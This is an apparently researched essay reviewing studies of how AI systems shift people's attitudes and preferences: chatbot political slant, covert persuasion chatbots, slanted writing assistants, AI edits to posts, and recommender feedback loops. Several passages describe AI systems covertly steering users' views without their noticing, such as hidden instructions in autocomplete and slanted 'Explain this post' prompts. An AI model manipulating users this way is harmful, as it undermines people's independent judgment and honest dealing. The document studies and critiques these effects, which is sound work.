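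Memory changed the slant of ChatGPT's answers by 0.16 SD more than it normally varies between attempts. The answers leaned towards the user's own party by 0.08 SD, which chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.07), and they weren't more partisan overall. These SDs describe differences between answers, so they can't be compared with the shifts in people's attitudes that Kalla measured. ChatGPT also rarely gave explicit advice. When people named a priority and asked whom they should have voted for, it named a better match in 34 of 616 answers. The analysis is preliminary and covers one product and one subject.

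If the lean is real, it points towards what the user already believes. That could create a feedback loop in which a partisan user gets slightly more partisan answers and becomes slightly more partisan. The evidence so far suggests that any such loop is weak. Kalla's chatbot deliberately pushed participants in a fixed direction for eight weeks, and their attitudes shifted by 0.034 SD. A faint, inconsistent slant should do less in the same time, unless people ask about politics much more often than Kalla's participants talked about the economic policy. In another experiment, AI conversations did not strengthen existing views, which also counts against the loop, although that experiment measured confidence over three weeks, not years.

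The effects of political slant could therefore compound, but this is unproven. Compounding would be more worrying on subjects such as which medicine or supplier to choose, where one system answers many questions. Its answers could consistently favor the same option, and few people would hear opposing messages like those in an election campaign.

### Who gets persuaded at all

The strong effects come from people whom researchers paid to talk with an AI. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that outside experiments, the difficult part is getting someone's attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, which is cheaper than the $100 for traditional campaigning, but not dramatically so.

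The average effect per message can be far smaller than the effect per conversation when few messages lead to a conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a US campaign firm, by its own count, sent more than 3 million text messages during the 2026 election campaign, which led to more than 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI agents, or about one for every 86 messages. If each conversation moved the voter by 0.36 SD, which is a generous assumption, and the other messages did nothing, the average effect per message would be about 0.004 SD.

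Kalla's covert chatbot moved its users by 0.034 SD on average, about eight times as much. So although the covert approach looks weak next to an open conversation, it could have the larger effect on a population if people already use the chatbot every day. The comparison is rough, because the firm may have texted the same person several times and the people who reply aren't typical. Still, it qualifies Kalla's conclusion, which is reassuring about how far covert argument moves one person in eight weeks, but less so about a company whose chatbot reaches hundreds of millions of people.

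Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI persuasion hasn't carried over from studies to the real world. If it had transformed elections, someone would probably have noticed by now. But a shift of one percentage point wouldn't be noticeable, because an ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. Such a poll could easily miss a change of the size Kalla found, whatever caused it.

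### Actions and attitudes

Attitude surveys can also miss some of persuasion's effects on behavior. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions on topics from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. In the second of two experiments, people the AI tried to persuade were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who talked with an AI about something neutral, but their support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

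The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. With so few data points, a true correlation of about 0.5 would still be compatible with the data. A second test with eight persuasion strategies also found no significant correlation. Of these strategies, packing the conversation with facts changed attitudes most but produced the fewest signatures.

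Attitudes also moved mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. If Nora already favours a carbon tax, a chatbot might lead her to sign a petition, give money or write to her representative without ever changing her rating of the tax. A survey like Kalla's, which measures only her view of the policy, would record no shift.

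## Writing with an assistant that favours one side

When Nora pauses while writing an email, her writing assistant sends her text to a language model, which predicts how it could continue. The prediction appears in grey after her cursor a second or two later. She can accept it with the Tab key, ask for another or keep typing. The model bases its next prediction on the email so far, including any words she has just accepted or typed, so an early suggestion can set the direction of a whole paragraph even if she rewrites every word of the suggestion.

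Most persuasive messages reach people as someone else's opinion. But Nora reads the assistant's suggested argument while she is still working out her own, and if she accepts the suggestion, it appears under her name.

### An essay about social media

Earlier experiments had found that biased suggestions can affect what people write in film and restaurant reviews. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether such suggestions can also change what people think about a public issue in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. On a page that looked like Reddit, a discussion site, 1,506 US adults wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which began preparing a suggestion whenever they paused for 0.75 seconds. For half of these participants,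 hidden instructions told the model to explain why social media is good for society, and for the other half, why it is bad.

Another 500 people then judged the essays sentence by sentence. A sentence in favour of social media counted as 1, a sentence against it as −1 and anything else as 0. On this scale, each assistant moved the average by about 0.29 towards its own side, or 0.5 SD. The shift was larger among people who finished quickly, so some of them probably accepted the assistant's text to save time. But it was still 0.34 SD among people who spent four to six minutes on the task.

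The writers' own attitudes shifted less than the opinions in their essays. In a survey after the writing task, 35% of those who had written alone said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. On the full answer scale, the favourable assistant shifted attitudes by 0.22 SD and the critical one by 0.19 SD, roughly 40% of the shift in the essays. Anyone who judged Nora's views by her emails could therefore greatly overestimate how much her assistant had changed her views.

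Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already shared the model's opinion, and 30% of those who disagreed with it, said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

The experiment had no neutral assistant, and using any assistant may change how people write. But the two slants moved attitudes in opposite directions by similar amounts, which a general effect of having an assistant can't explain. Jakesch and colleagues also didn't ask for people's opinions beforehand, because they worried that stating an opinion would commit people to it. Random assignment makes this less of a problem for the averages, but without those earlier opinions we can't tell which individuals changed their minds.

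### More issues, a list and a warning

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. They preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data. In one, 1,485 people wrote about whether schools should use standardised tests. Some wrote alone, and some had an assistant whose suggestions, about 24 words long, favoured the tests. Others read a list of the model's arguments for the tests before writing alone.

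In *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), people who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who had written alone. If the standard deviation was about 1.2 points, which is plausible for a divisive question, the difference would be around 0.4 standard deviations, about as large as the effect of the single open conversation in Kalla's experiment.

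The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list. So arguments seem to work better as suggestions than as a list, but the comparison doesn't show why. People saw the list before they started writing and the suggestions while they wrote, which was closer to the final survey. The suggestions also continued what each person had just typed and appeared where the person was looking, while a list is easier to skim.

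About 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its words, yet their attitudes also shifted, ending up closer to the model's position than those of people who wrote alone. The comparison probably understates this shift, although self-selection would normally make such a result hard to trust. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none probably started further from its position than average.

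This is a problem for the reversibility test, which counts a rejected suggestion as an influence that the person has resisted. Nora has to read a suggestion to reject it on its merits, and reading it may be enough to affect her view in a way that deleting the text doesn't undo.

The other experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Its 1,097 participants had given their opinions weeks earlier, and each wrote about one of the four issues. The assistant, based on the newer GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the issue. People who used it moved from their earlier answers towards its position, while people who wrote alone didn't.

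Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. That may be slightly too strong. If the experiment had four groups of equal size, the 95% margin of error on a comparison between two of them would be about ±0.17 SD, or somewhat less after adjusting for the earlier answers. A warning that removed a quarter of a 0.4 SD shift could easily have gone undetected, though one that removed most of it would probably have been detected.

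Perhaps warnings do so little because people don't think the bias they have heard about applies to the sentence in front of them. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Nora also can't tell from a warning which arguments the assistant is leaving out.

### How a suggestion becomes the writer's own idea

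People normally begin an opinion piece by searching their memory for experiences and arguments, then put what they find into words. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how inline suggestions change this order. They asked 19 people to write about social media with a slanted assistant, then immediately replayed each person's session with them, pausing to ask what they had been thinking.

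Many of the writers had barely begun to think when the first suggestion arrived, and they switched to judging whether they agreed with it. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one said. Their standard for agreeing was often low. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Those suggestions brought in fake news, mental health and harassment, none of which the participant had intended to discuss.

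Writers then shortened the suggestions, swapped in words they used more often and added examples from their own lives, usually without changing the underlying idea. Even people who rejected a suggestion sometimes wrote a reply to it, so the assistant still determined the topic.

Yet they felt in control throughout. One participant saw in the replay that the essay had moved away from a neutral starting position, and was comfortable with that: "I always thought that if I disagreed with it, I could take it back." The reversibility test relies on the same reasoning. The writer could have taken back any sentence, but she could only compare it with the alternatives that had come to mind, and the assistant had influenced those too.

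Trust also grew within a single session for two participants, who read the suggestions carefully for the first few sentences and later began to press Tab before they had finished reading. This is a small example of feedback, because earlier agreement increased the effect of later suggestions. The feedback was negative for three others, who grew more and more irritated by suggestions that didn't fit their opinions or style. One of them typed faster to leave no pause for the assistant to fill.

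Bhat and colleagues compared these accounts with logs of 1,291 writing sessions. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but saved only about 7.5% of their time, finishing in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. If the same software had offered suggestions during the pauses of people who wrote alone, the suggestions would have been visible for only 72 seconds. People with an assistant presumably spent the extra time reading and judging the suggestions.

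People with the favourable assistant also wrote more about global connections and keeping up with friends, while people with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. The more suggestions people saw on a topic, the more they wrote about it, even when Bhat and colleagues counted only the words people had typed themselves. This last result is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because the model continues whatever the writer has begun, so someone who starts on bullying will get more suggestions about bullying. The difference between the two groups doesn't have this problem, because people were randomly assigned to an assistant.

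The logs come from the 2023 experiment, so analysing them explains its result but does not replicate it. Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman worked on all three studies. In the research described here, no independent group has yet confirmed the main effect.

### Why do attitudes move?

The simplest explanation is that the suggestions contain information. Nora may not have known that a carbon tax can fund a rebate, and her view changes when she finds out. Facts seem to persuade people most in conversations with AI, so they probably have some effect here too.

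Jakesch and colleagues doubt that information explains everything. They point out that essays leaned towards the model's side from the first sentence, whereas good arguments should have convinced people gradually, and that most people noticed neither the slant nor its effect on them. Neither point is decisive. The essays include text the model wrote, which would make them lean from the start whatever the writers believed. People can also learn a true fact from a one-sided source without noticing the slant. The comparison with the list is better evidence, since the list also contained the model's arguments and had less effect.

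Another explanation is self-persuasion, in which people talk themselves into a view by expressing it. Psychologists have explained this in several ways. According to cognitive dissonance theory, it is uncomfortable to have written one thing while believing another, and people can relieve the discomfort by changing the belief. Self-perception theory holds that people with no firm attitude work out what they think from what they have done, much as an observer would: "I wrote in favour of the tests, so I suppose I'm in favour of them." (Coming to like an option because one has chosen it is a related effect.)

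Self-persuasion fits the findings that text and attitudes moved in the same direction and that a writing assistant had a larger effect than a list. It fits less well with the 30% who accepted no suggestions. They may have expressed the suggested ideas in their own words, as some of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees did, and then self-persuasion would still apply. But interviewees who rejected a suggestion sometimes argued against it. If people are persuaded by what they write, those interviewees should move away from the assistant's position.

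The remaining explanation is attention. Nora knows reasons for and against a carbon tax, and her answer to a survey depends partly on which she has just been thinking about. The assistant keeps bringing up the reasons on one side, and reading them leaves her less time to think of others. Williams-Ceci, whom Dolan interviewed, mentions a version of this called biased scanning, in which the suggested viewpoints become easier to recall. She also says the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism.

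Attention explains more of the results than the alternatives do. People who accept no suggestions still read them, and a warning doesn't supply the arguments that failed to come to mind. A list that people read before writing competes for attention with everything they think of afterwards, whereas suggestions keep arriving as they write. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* offers some support from a different task, in which trainee teachers chose teaching plans for classroom scenarios. Misleading AI advice had less influence on those who recorded their own choice before seeing it. They may have already thought the question through, or they may have been reluctant to abandon an answer they had given.

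Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help. The interviews suggest this is sensible, but a habit that works for a researcher who studies the problem may be hard to keep up when using an email program that responds within two seconds.

Which explanation is right matters for preference drift because they differ in how long the shift would last. If the survey answers reflect whatever was on people's minds at the time, most of the shift could be gone by the next day. The memory of a fact can last longer, and so can the memory of having argued for something, especially if colleagues have read the argument and expect Nora to stand by it.

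### Assistants that nobody slanted on purpose

The assistants in these experiments were far more one-sided than an ordinary one. When Jakesch and colleagues had people rate a sample of the GPT-3 suggestions, 86% of the full sentences supported the intended side. With only a hidden instruction at the start, the model tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before each writer's latest sentence. Without such instructions, autocomplete mostly continues in the direction the writer has already taken. It is therefore less likely to push writers steadily towards one side, though it may strengthen whatever view they began with.

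Nora's exposure is also much lower than the participants'. They spent their whole session on one contested question, while most of her 4,600 completions a year are about meeting times and attachments.

Ordinary models can still shift the stance of a text. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute, tested this with nine language models. The researchers gave the models social media posts and arguments that people had written on contested topics. They asked the models to improve the posts, or to turn the arguments into posts, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Software scored the stance of each text before and after the models' changes, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

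The models' edits favoured one side on most topics, for example leaning towards gun control and against atheism. The main analysis left out any edited post that had switched sides, assuming that a user would notice and not publish it. It therefore covered only shifts within a side, such as from a lukewarm endorsement to a warm one.

The lean may not be political. Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable to feminism, but also to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Perhaps "improving" a post partly means making it more positive about its subject. The scoring software was also wrong about roughly 13% of the human-written posts, and no human readers checked whether the edited posts seemed to take a different position.

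In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of distortion. They told each of nine models to write an argument for one of five positions, ranging from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and then had the same model identify the position from the text alone. Across 112 debate topics, no model recovered the original position more than 70% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recovered strong agreement in over 99% of cases but mild agreement in only 15%. Models often labelled mild positions as strong, and some of the error arose when they read the text rather than when they wrote it.

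Assistants that push everyone the same way may move the average opinion. If they instead strengthen mild views on both sides, the average may stay the same while many individuals' views change, and a survey that reports only averages would not show this.

Both studies measured texts, and Nora's text can shift without her attitude changing. When she asks for an edit, she has already written down what she thinks, so the assistant can't interrupt her first thoughts as autocomplete does. She could still persuade herself if she publishes the stronger version and comes to see it as her own.

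A company can also slant an AI feature with a few words in its instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues had X's Grok model explain 78 posts about abortion, using the published instructions for the social network's "Explain this post" feature. Grok's claims supported the post's position 24 percentage points more often when the post was pro-life (95% interval 9 to 38). Without a guideline that encouraged Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives", the difference was no longer statistically significant. The feature is for readers rather than writers, but writing assistants also follow instructions that their users never see.

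### When people read each other's edited posts

An edit can affect readers even if it does not change the writer's own view. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled a network in which each person's opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion and the opinions she reads in other people's AI-edited posts.

Suppose the average opinion on a carbon tax is 50 out of 100, and the AI moves every post a fifth of the way towards 55. The average post then expresses an opinion of 51. If people give 30% of the weight to their original opinions and 70% to what they read, and all have equal influence, the average opinion rises by 0.7 points. Their next posts start from there, and the AI edits those as well. The shift reaches 1.1 points after the second round and levels off at about 1.6:

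long-run shift = 0.7 × 1 ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 1.6

The 1 is the AI's initial shift, and 0.8 is the share of any difference in opinion that survives its editing. This is the earlier feedback equation, except that the feedback now comes through other people. In simulations on a real Twitter network, with 60% of users letting the AI edit their posts, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average one-off shift.

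The opinions in those simulations were invented, and the result depends on how readily people adopt what they read. Real readers skip most posts and distrust many of the rest. LinkedIn withdrew its AI feature for improving posts after more than two years, but Tsirtsis and colleagues had no data on how it affected anyone's opinions.

### What happens after the session

Neither Jakesch and colleagues nor Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether the shift in attitudes lasts. Both measured it in the same session as the writing. Dolan notes that it is unclear whether the shift persists for weeks or months, or whether repeated use compounds it. The earlier survey in the experiment on four political issues gives a starting point for each person, but only a later survey could show whether the shift lasts.

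Without those measurements, even a well-established effect of one session is a poor guide to the effect of a year's use. Suppose Nora writes about the carbon tax once a week with a slanted assistant, and each session shifts her attitude by 0.2 SD. If each shift fades by 90% every week, the total levels off at 0.22 SD, barely more than one session produces. If each shift instead fades as slowly as the effect of a persuasive conversation does in its first month, with about 40% left after four weeks, the total approaches 1 SD, though saturation would probably keep it well below that.

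If 40% of a 0.2 SD shift remained after a month, a follow-up would need about 2,450 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Surveying everyone beforehand could reduce that to roughly 900 per group if earlier and later answers correlated at 0.8. To learn whether the effects accumulate, researchers would also have to compare one session with several, as with persuasive conversations.

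## How accepting an option changes the liking for it

Accepting a suggestion is a small choice. When Nora takes the first film recommended to her, she passes over the one next to it, and choosing may leave her liking the first film a little more and the second a little less. Psychologists call this choice-induced preference change. If accepting things makes people like them more, Nora's tastes could drift towards whatever her software offers that she doesn't refuse, even if the software doesn't argue for its suggestions or slant them.

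In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm published the first experiment on how choosing an item changes how much people like it, and researchers have repeated it many times since. In his method, the free-choice paradigm, people rate a set of items, such as posters or music albums, then choose between two they rated about equally, then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls, and researchers add the rise and the fall to get the "spread". If Nora rates two posters 7 out of 10, picks one, and then rates it 7.5 and the other 6.5, the spread is 1 point.

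The usual explanation is that people adjust their liking to fit their choice, which reduces the cognitive dissonance of having rejected a poster with some good points and chosen one with some bad points.

### How ratings can spread when nobody's liking has changed

For about fifty years, most psychologists took the spread as evidence that choosing changes preferences. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), argued that it isn't evidence of this, because the same spread appears even when preferences are perfectly stable. This happens as long as ratings are a little imprecise and choices depend at least partly on what people like.

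Suppose people's true liking is 6 out of 10 for half of the posters and 8 for the other half, and each rating is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. A poster rated 7 is then equally likely to be a 6 rated too high or an 8 rated too low. If two posters are both rated 7, their true values are 6 and 6, 6 and 8, 8 and 6, or 8 and 8, all equally likely. If people choose the poster they like more, and choose at random when they like both equally, the chosen poster's true value is 8 in three cases out of four and 6 in the other. The chosen poster therefore averages 7.5, and the rejected poster averages 6.5.

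When people rate the posters again, their errors average out, so the mean ratings are 7.5 and 6.5. The ratings now differ by 1 point, even though nobody's liking changed. The choice revealed a difference that the first ratings did not show.

Chen and Risen found the same problem in an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007) with four-year-olds. The children chose between two stickers that they had rated equally, and then between the rejected sticker and a third with the same rating. They took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, but this doesn't show that rejecting it made them like it less, because children with stable preferences should take it about a third of the time. Three rankings of the stickers put the chosen one above the rejected one, and only one of those also puts the rejected one above the third.

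To measure the problem in adults, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half of the students chose before the second ranking, and the others chose after it, when the choice could no longer affect the rankings. The spread was 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would keep the print they chose. The spreads were 1.94 and 0.94 places, and the difference was close to statistical significance (p = 0.06).

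Other researchers have criticised the argument. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), showed that its mathematical proof was incorrect as stated, though a version of the result still holds. *When Flexibility Is Stable* (2012) reports the criticism that the argument matters less the more random people's choices are. Neither criticism accounts for the 1.75 places of spread that appeared before anyone had chosen.

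Researchers who study AI suggestions from usage records can make Brehm's mistake. People who accepted a suggested restaurant may later rate it more highly than people who ignored the suggestion. Accepting the suggestion may have made them like the restaurant more, or they may have accepted it because they already liked that kind of food.

### Choices that reveal nothing

Researchers can avoid this problem by arranging a choice that can't depend on what people like. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) describes an experiment in which participants believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed on a screen for two milliseconds. The screen actually showed meaningless strings of letters. Participants' liking still rose for the destinations they thought they had chosen, but it didn't change when a computer chose for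 them.

Another approach is to use Chen and Risen's second group as a control and subtract its spread. Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that used one of these two methods and found an average effect of 0.26 SD (95% interval 0.10 to 0.42). An earlier review of studies without such controls had found 0.61 SD. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) later combined 43 studies that avoided the problem, with 2,191 participants, and found an effect of 0.40 SD (95% interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no sign that unpublished null results explained the effect.

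Choosing does seem to change liking, though by less than psychologists once thought. In Chen and Risen's second experiment, choosing widened the gap between two prints by one place in a ranking of 15, which works out at 0.38 SD. The SD in such experiments usually describes how much this widening varies from person to person, not how much people differ in their liking, so it would be a mistake to conclude that picking a print changes people as much as the open conversation in Kalla's experiment did.

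The effect also depends on the kind of choice. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested it with real money in a preregistered online experiment. Participants first chose between a lottery and a variant that was plainly better or plainly worse, such as one with the same odds and a prize 20 pence higher. The researchers assigned the better or worse variant at random, which effectively determined whether people chose or rejected the original. People then chose between the original and an unfamiliar lottery, neither of which was obviously better. They did this for eight pairs, and the analysis covered the 586 people who had always taken the better lottery in the first stage. Those who had chosen the originals in that stage picked them an average of 6.05 times out of eight in the second, compared with 6.02 times for those who had rejected them.

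This is good evidence against the idea that choosing something always makes people want it more. But an obvious choice involves no sacrifice, so it creates little dissonance, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic say that choices with trade-offs are a separate question. A lottery's value is also written on the screen, so people have less room to reinterpret it than they do with a poster. Many of Nora's 4,600 accepted completions resemble the obvious lotteries. Accepting "Kind regards" probably doesn't change her tastes, though picking one of two equally appealing films might.

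### Defending a choice one never made

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then sometimes presented the other face as the one they had picked. Participants often failed to notice and explained why they preferred it. Psychologists call this choice blindness. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes the same effect in a jam taste test, where experimenters secretly switched the flavours and people justified a choice they had not made. In later experiments, people rated the option falsely presented as their choice more highly and became more likely to choose it the next time. Their original choice can't explain this change, since they had picked the other option.

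*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments in Sweden that tried this with political views, with 372 participants in total. Participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 statements, for example that the state should take over schools from local councils. Each then went over four answers with an experimenter. The software had moved two of the four, chosen at random, to the opposite side of the scale. Participants read each statement aloud and stated their position, and half of them also had to explain it.

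Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later, on a scale from 0 to 100, their views on the altered statements had moved 12 to 13 points towards the false answer, compared with their views on the unaltered ones. After a week, the shift was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second, or 36% and 60% of the original shift. These averages include the answers that people had noticed and corrected.

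The shift was initially about 21 points larger for altered answers that participants left uncorrected than for those they corrected, and 13 to 14 points larger a week later. By then, 41% to 47% of the uncorrected answers were on the opposite side of the scale from the participant's original answer, compared with 12% to 17% of unaltered answers. But participants determined which alterations went uncorrected, and they tended to miss those on questions where they felt less sure. This selection is a milder form of the problem that Chen and Risen identified.

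Another of the conclusions has the same weakness. Strandberg and colleagues report that giving reasons made the shift considerably larger, by about 10 points among the altered answers that people didn't correct. But people who had to give reasons also corrected more of the alterations, so the uncorrected answers in the two groups may not be comparable. Across all altered answers, giving reasons added only about 3 points in each experiment, which could be due to chance. People who talked for longer shifted significantly more only on the answers they corrected, and the time measured for those answers included making the correction.

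A button for changing the answer stayed on the screen, so the influence passed the reversibility test as easily as anything in Nora's day. People still let half of the false answers through. People have to notice an influence to undo it, and many of them mistook the false answer for their own.

It is unclear how long such shifts last beyond a week. In a study of faces, Taya and colleagues (2014) found a change at first but none a week later. Izuma and Murayama point out that no significant difference from the control condition was reported at the three-year follow-up of a free-choice experiment.

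An AI system might do something similar by accident. An assistant with a memory might plan Nora's holiday around her "preference for quiet places", which it inferred from one trip when she had a cold. If she doesn't correct it, she may start to choose quiet places herself. The Swedish experiments make this plausible, but their participants had just given their real answers and were discussing them face to face with a researcher. A remark on a screen might have a weaker effect, or a stronger one if Nora no longer remembers what she originally said.

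### Scores and defaults

Streaming services and shops often show a number next to each item, such as a prediction that the user will give a film 4.5 stars. People's judgements tend to move towards a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, examines whether such predictions affect how much people say they like an item when they consume it. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) describes three laboratory experiments on the question, two of them with television programmes. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019), which is about less biasing ways to display ratings, reports that the earlier work found the predictions significantly influenced both people's ratings and their economic behaviour.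 In *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences*, the same researchers compared personalised predictions with other users' average ratings, which many shops display.

A person's rating can change without their preference changing. Nora may enjoy a film exactly as much as she would have without the prediction, but be unsure whether "quite good" means three stars or four. A better test would be whether she later picks similar films when no score is visible.

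Even if a prediction changes only a person's rating and not their liking, it can distort the recommender's data. Suppose Nora would have given a film 3 stars, but the system predicts 5 and the prediction pulls her rating a quarter of the way, to 3.5. The prediction then appears to be off by 1.5 stars instead of 2. The system also records that she likes such films half a star more than she does, and may offer her more of them.

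Unlike a score, a default takes effect unless the person changes it. For example, the next video starts by itself, or a travel assistant fills in a hotel that Nora can replace. Defaults could create preferences in more than one way, but the evidence on choosing doesn't necessarily apply to them. In the experiment with invisible holiday destinations, liking rose only when people believed they had made the choice. Nora wouldn't believe she had chosen a hotel if she never noticed the default, but she might if she looked at it and confirmed it, particularly if she hesitated first.

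The mere exposure effect could also increase liking, since it doesn't require a choice. Self-perception could also create a preference if people forget the circumstances in which they acted. Alós-Ferrer and Granic give the example of a shopper who remembers buying a shampoo, concludes that she must like it and buys it again. She has forgotten that she was in a hurry or that the shampoo was on sale. Similarly, Nora might look back at months of cooking videos and decide that she loves cooking, although most of them played automatically.

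### Learning what one likes

A simpler explanation for much of this is what economists call preference discovery. People learn their tastes through experience, and their choices determine which experiences they have. Someone who has never tried Georgian food can't know how much she likes it. If Nora accepts a suggested Georgian restaurant, enjoys the meal and goes back, she has learned something about her taste, and it would be odd to say that accepting the suggestion changed it.

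Learning can't easily explain the best laboratory results. Participants who "chose" between meaningless strings of letters learned nothing about the destinations, and the Swedish participants received no new information about schools. But those experiments deliberately excluded experience of the chosen option, whereas people who accept a recommendation usually go on to experience it, as Nora does when she watches the film she picked. The effect of choosing could be real but much smaller than the effect of watching.

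The two explanations make different predictions. Learning should sometimes lower liking, because some meals are disappointing, and it should slow down once Nora knows a cuisine well. Choice-induced change should raise liking even for mediocre options, as long as she believes she picked them. Researchers could separate the two by showing everyone the same two films and randomly assigning people either to believe they chose one of them or to know that someone else did. If liking rises equally in both groups, the film caused the rise, not the choice.

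Discovery can still produce an induced shift. If the recommender offers Nora Georgian food but never Ethiopian, she discovers that she loves Georgian food without finding out whether she likes Ethiopian. Everything she learns about herself may be accurate, but the overall direction of her preferences still depends on what she was able to try.

### From one acceptance to the next

All this suggests a possible loop. Nora accepts a cooking video and likes cooking slightly more as a result. The recommender offers her more cooking videos, she accepts some of them, and her liking rises again.

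Laboratory experiments give good evidence for the first step, from accepting an option to liking it more, when the choice is close, but there is no such evidence for the obvious choices between lotteries. These experiments didn't involve AI suggestions, so applying them to Nora's feed is an inference. The attitude shifts among people who write with slanted assistants fit the idea but could have other explanations.

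The next step, from liking to being offered more, mostly happens by design, although the recommender responds to what Nora picks, not how much she likes it. Her feed can therefore fill up with cooking, and she can watch more of it, without her taste changing. The loop changes her preferences only if each extra acceptance adds to her liking. The experiments described here don't test that, because they measured the effect of a single choice or false answer.

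The strength of the loop is the product of its steps. Suppose that for each point Nora's liking for cooking has risen, the recommender shows her ten more cooking videos a month. She watches half of them, and each one she watches raises her liking by 0.02 points. The feedback is then 10 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.1. In the earlier example with 40% retention and a monthly push of 1 point, this raises the ceiling from 1.67 to 2 points. If watching the extra videos didn't raise her liking, the feedback would be zero, however many the recommender showed her.

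The loop may also weaken with repetition. According to dissonance theory, a choice changes liking most when the options are almost equally appealing. As Nora comes to prefer cooking videos, choosing them over the alternatives becomes easy, so each further choice should add less. But much of the evidence that hard choices have larger effects comes from the original free-choice paradigm, and Izuma and Murayama produced the same pattern in a simulation in which preferences never changed.

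A direct test would start from two films that a person has rated equally. The recommender would put one first at random, let the person choose, and ask for new ratings before she watches either. Researchers would compare the new ratings of the first-placed and second-placed films, regardless of which film each person chose. If 70% of people choose the first film, the gap in liking between the two positions should be 40% of the true effect of choosing (0.7 − 0.3), so the experiment would need many participants. It would also need a group that sees the same order without choosing, because people may take a film's position as a sign of its quality. Repeating the procedure every week with similar films would show whether the second and tenth acceptances still add to the liking.

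## How recommenders and their users shape each other

A recommender changes along with its users. It predicts which videos Nora will watch, shows her some of them and retrains on her responses. If her taste has moved a little towards what she saw, her next recommendations will reflect that change.

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo and Yao (2026) describe a field experiment that captured the recommender's half of this loop. They studied a campaign on a short-video platform that aimed to weaken habits of heavy use. Late-night use instead rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. They argue that the campaign showed people content the recommender wouldn't normally have tried on them, that many of them liked it, and that the recommender learned from their responses and kept serving it. On this account,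 users' tastes need not have changed, because the demand already existed.

Usage records alone rarely show whether a user's taste changed or the recommender just learned it more accurately. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) raises a third possibility, that the recommender has trained the user to act in ways that raise its score. The recommender's predictions can improve in all three cases. Much of the research on how recommenders affect users therefore uses mathematical models.

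### A model of taste that follows the feed

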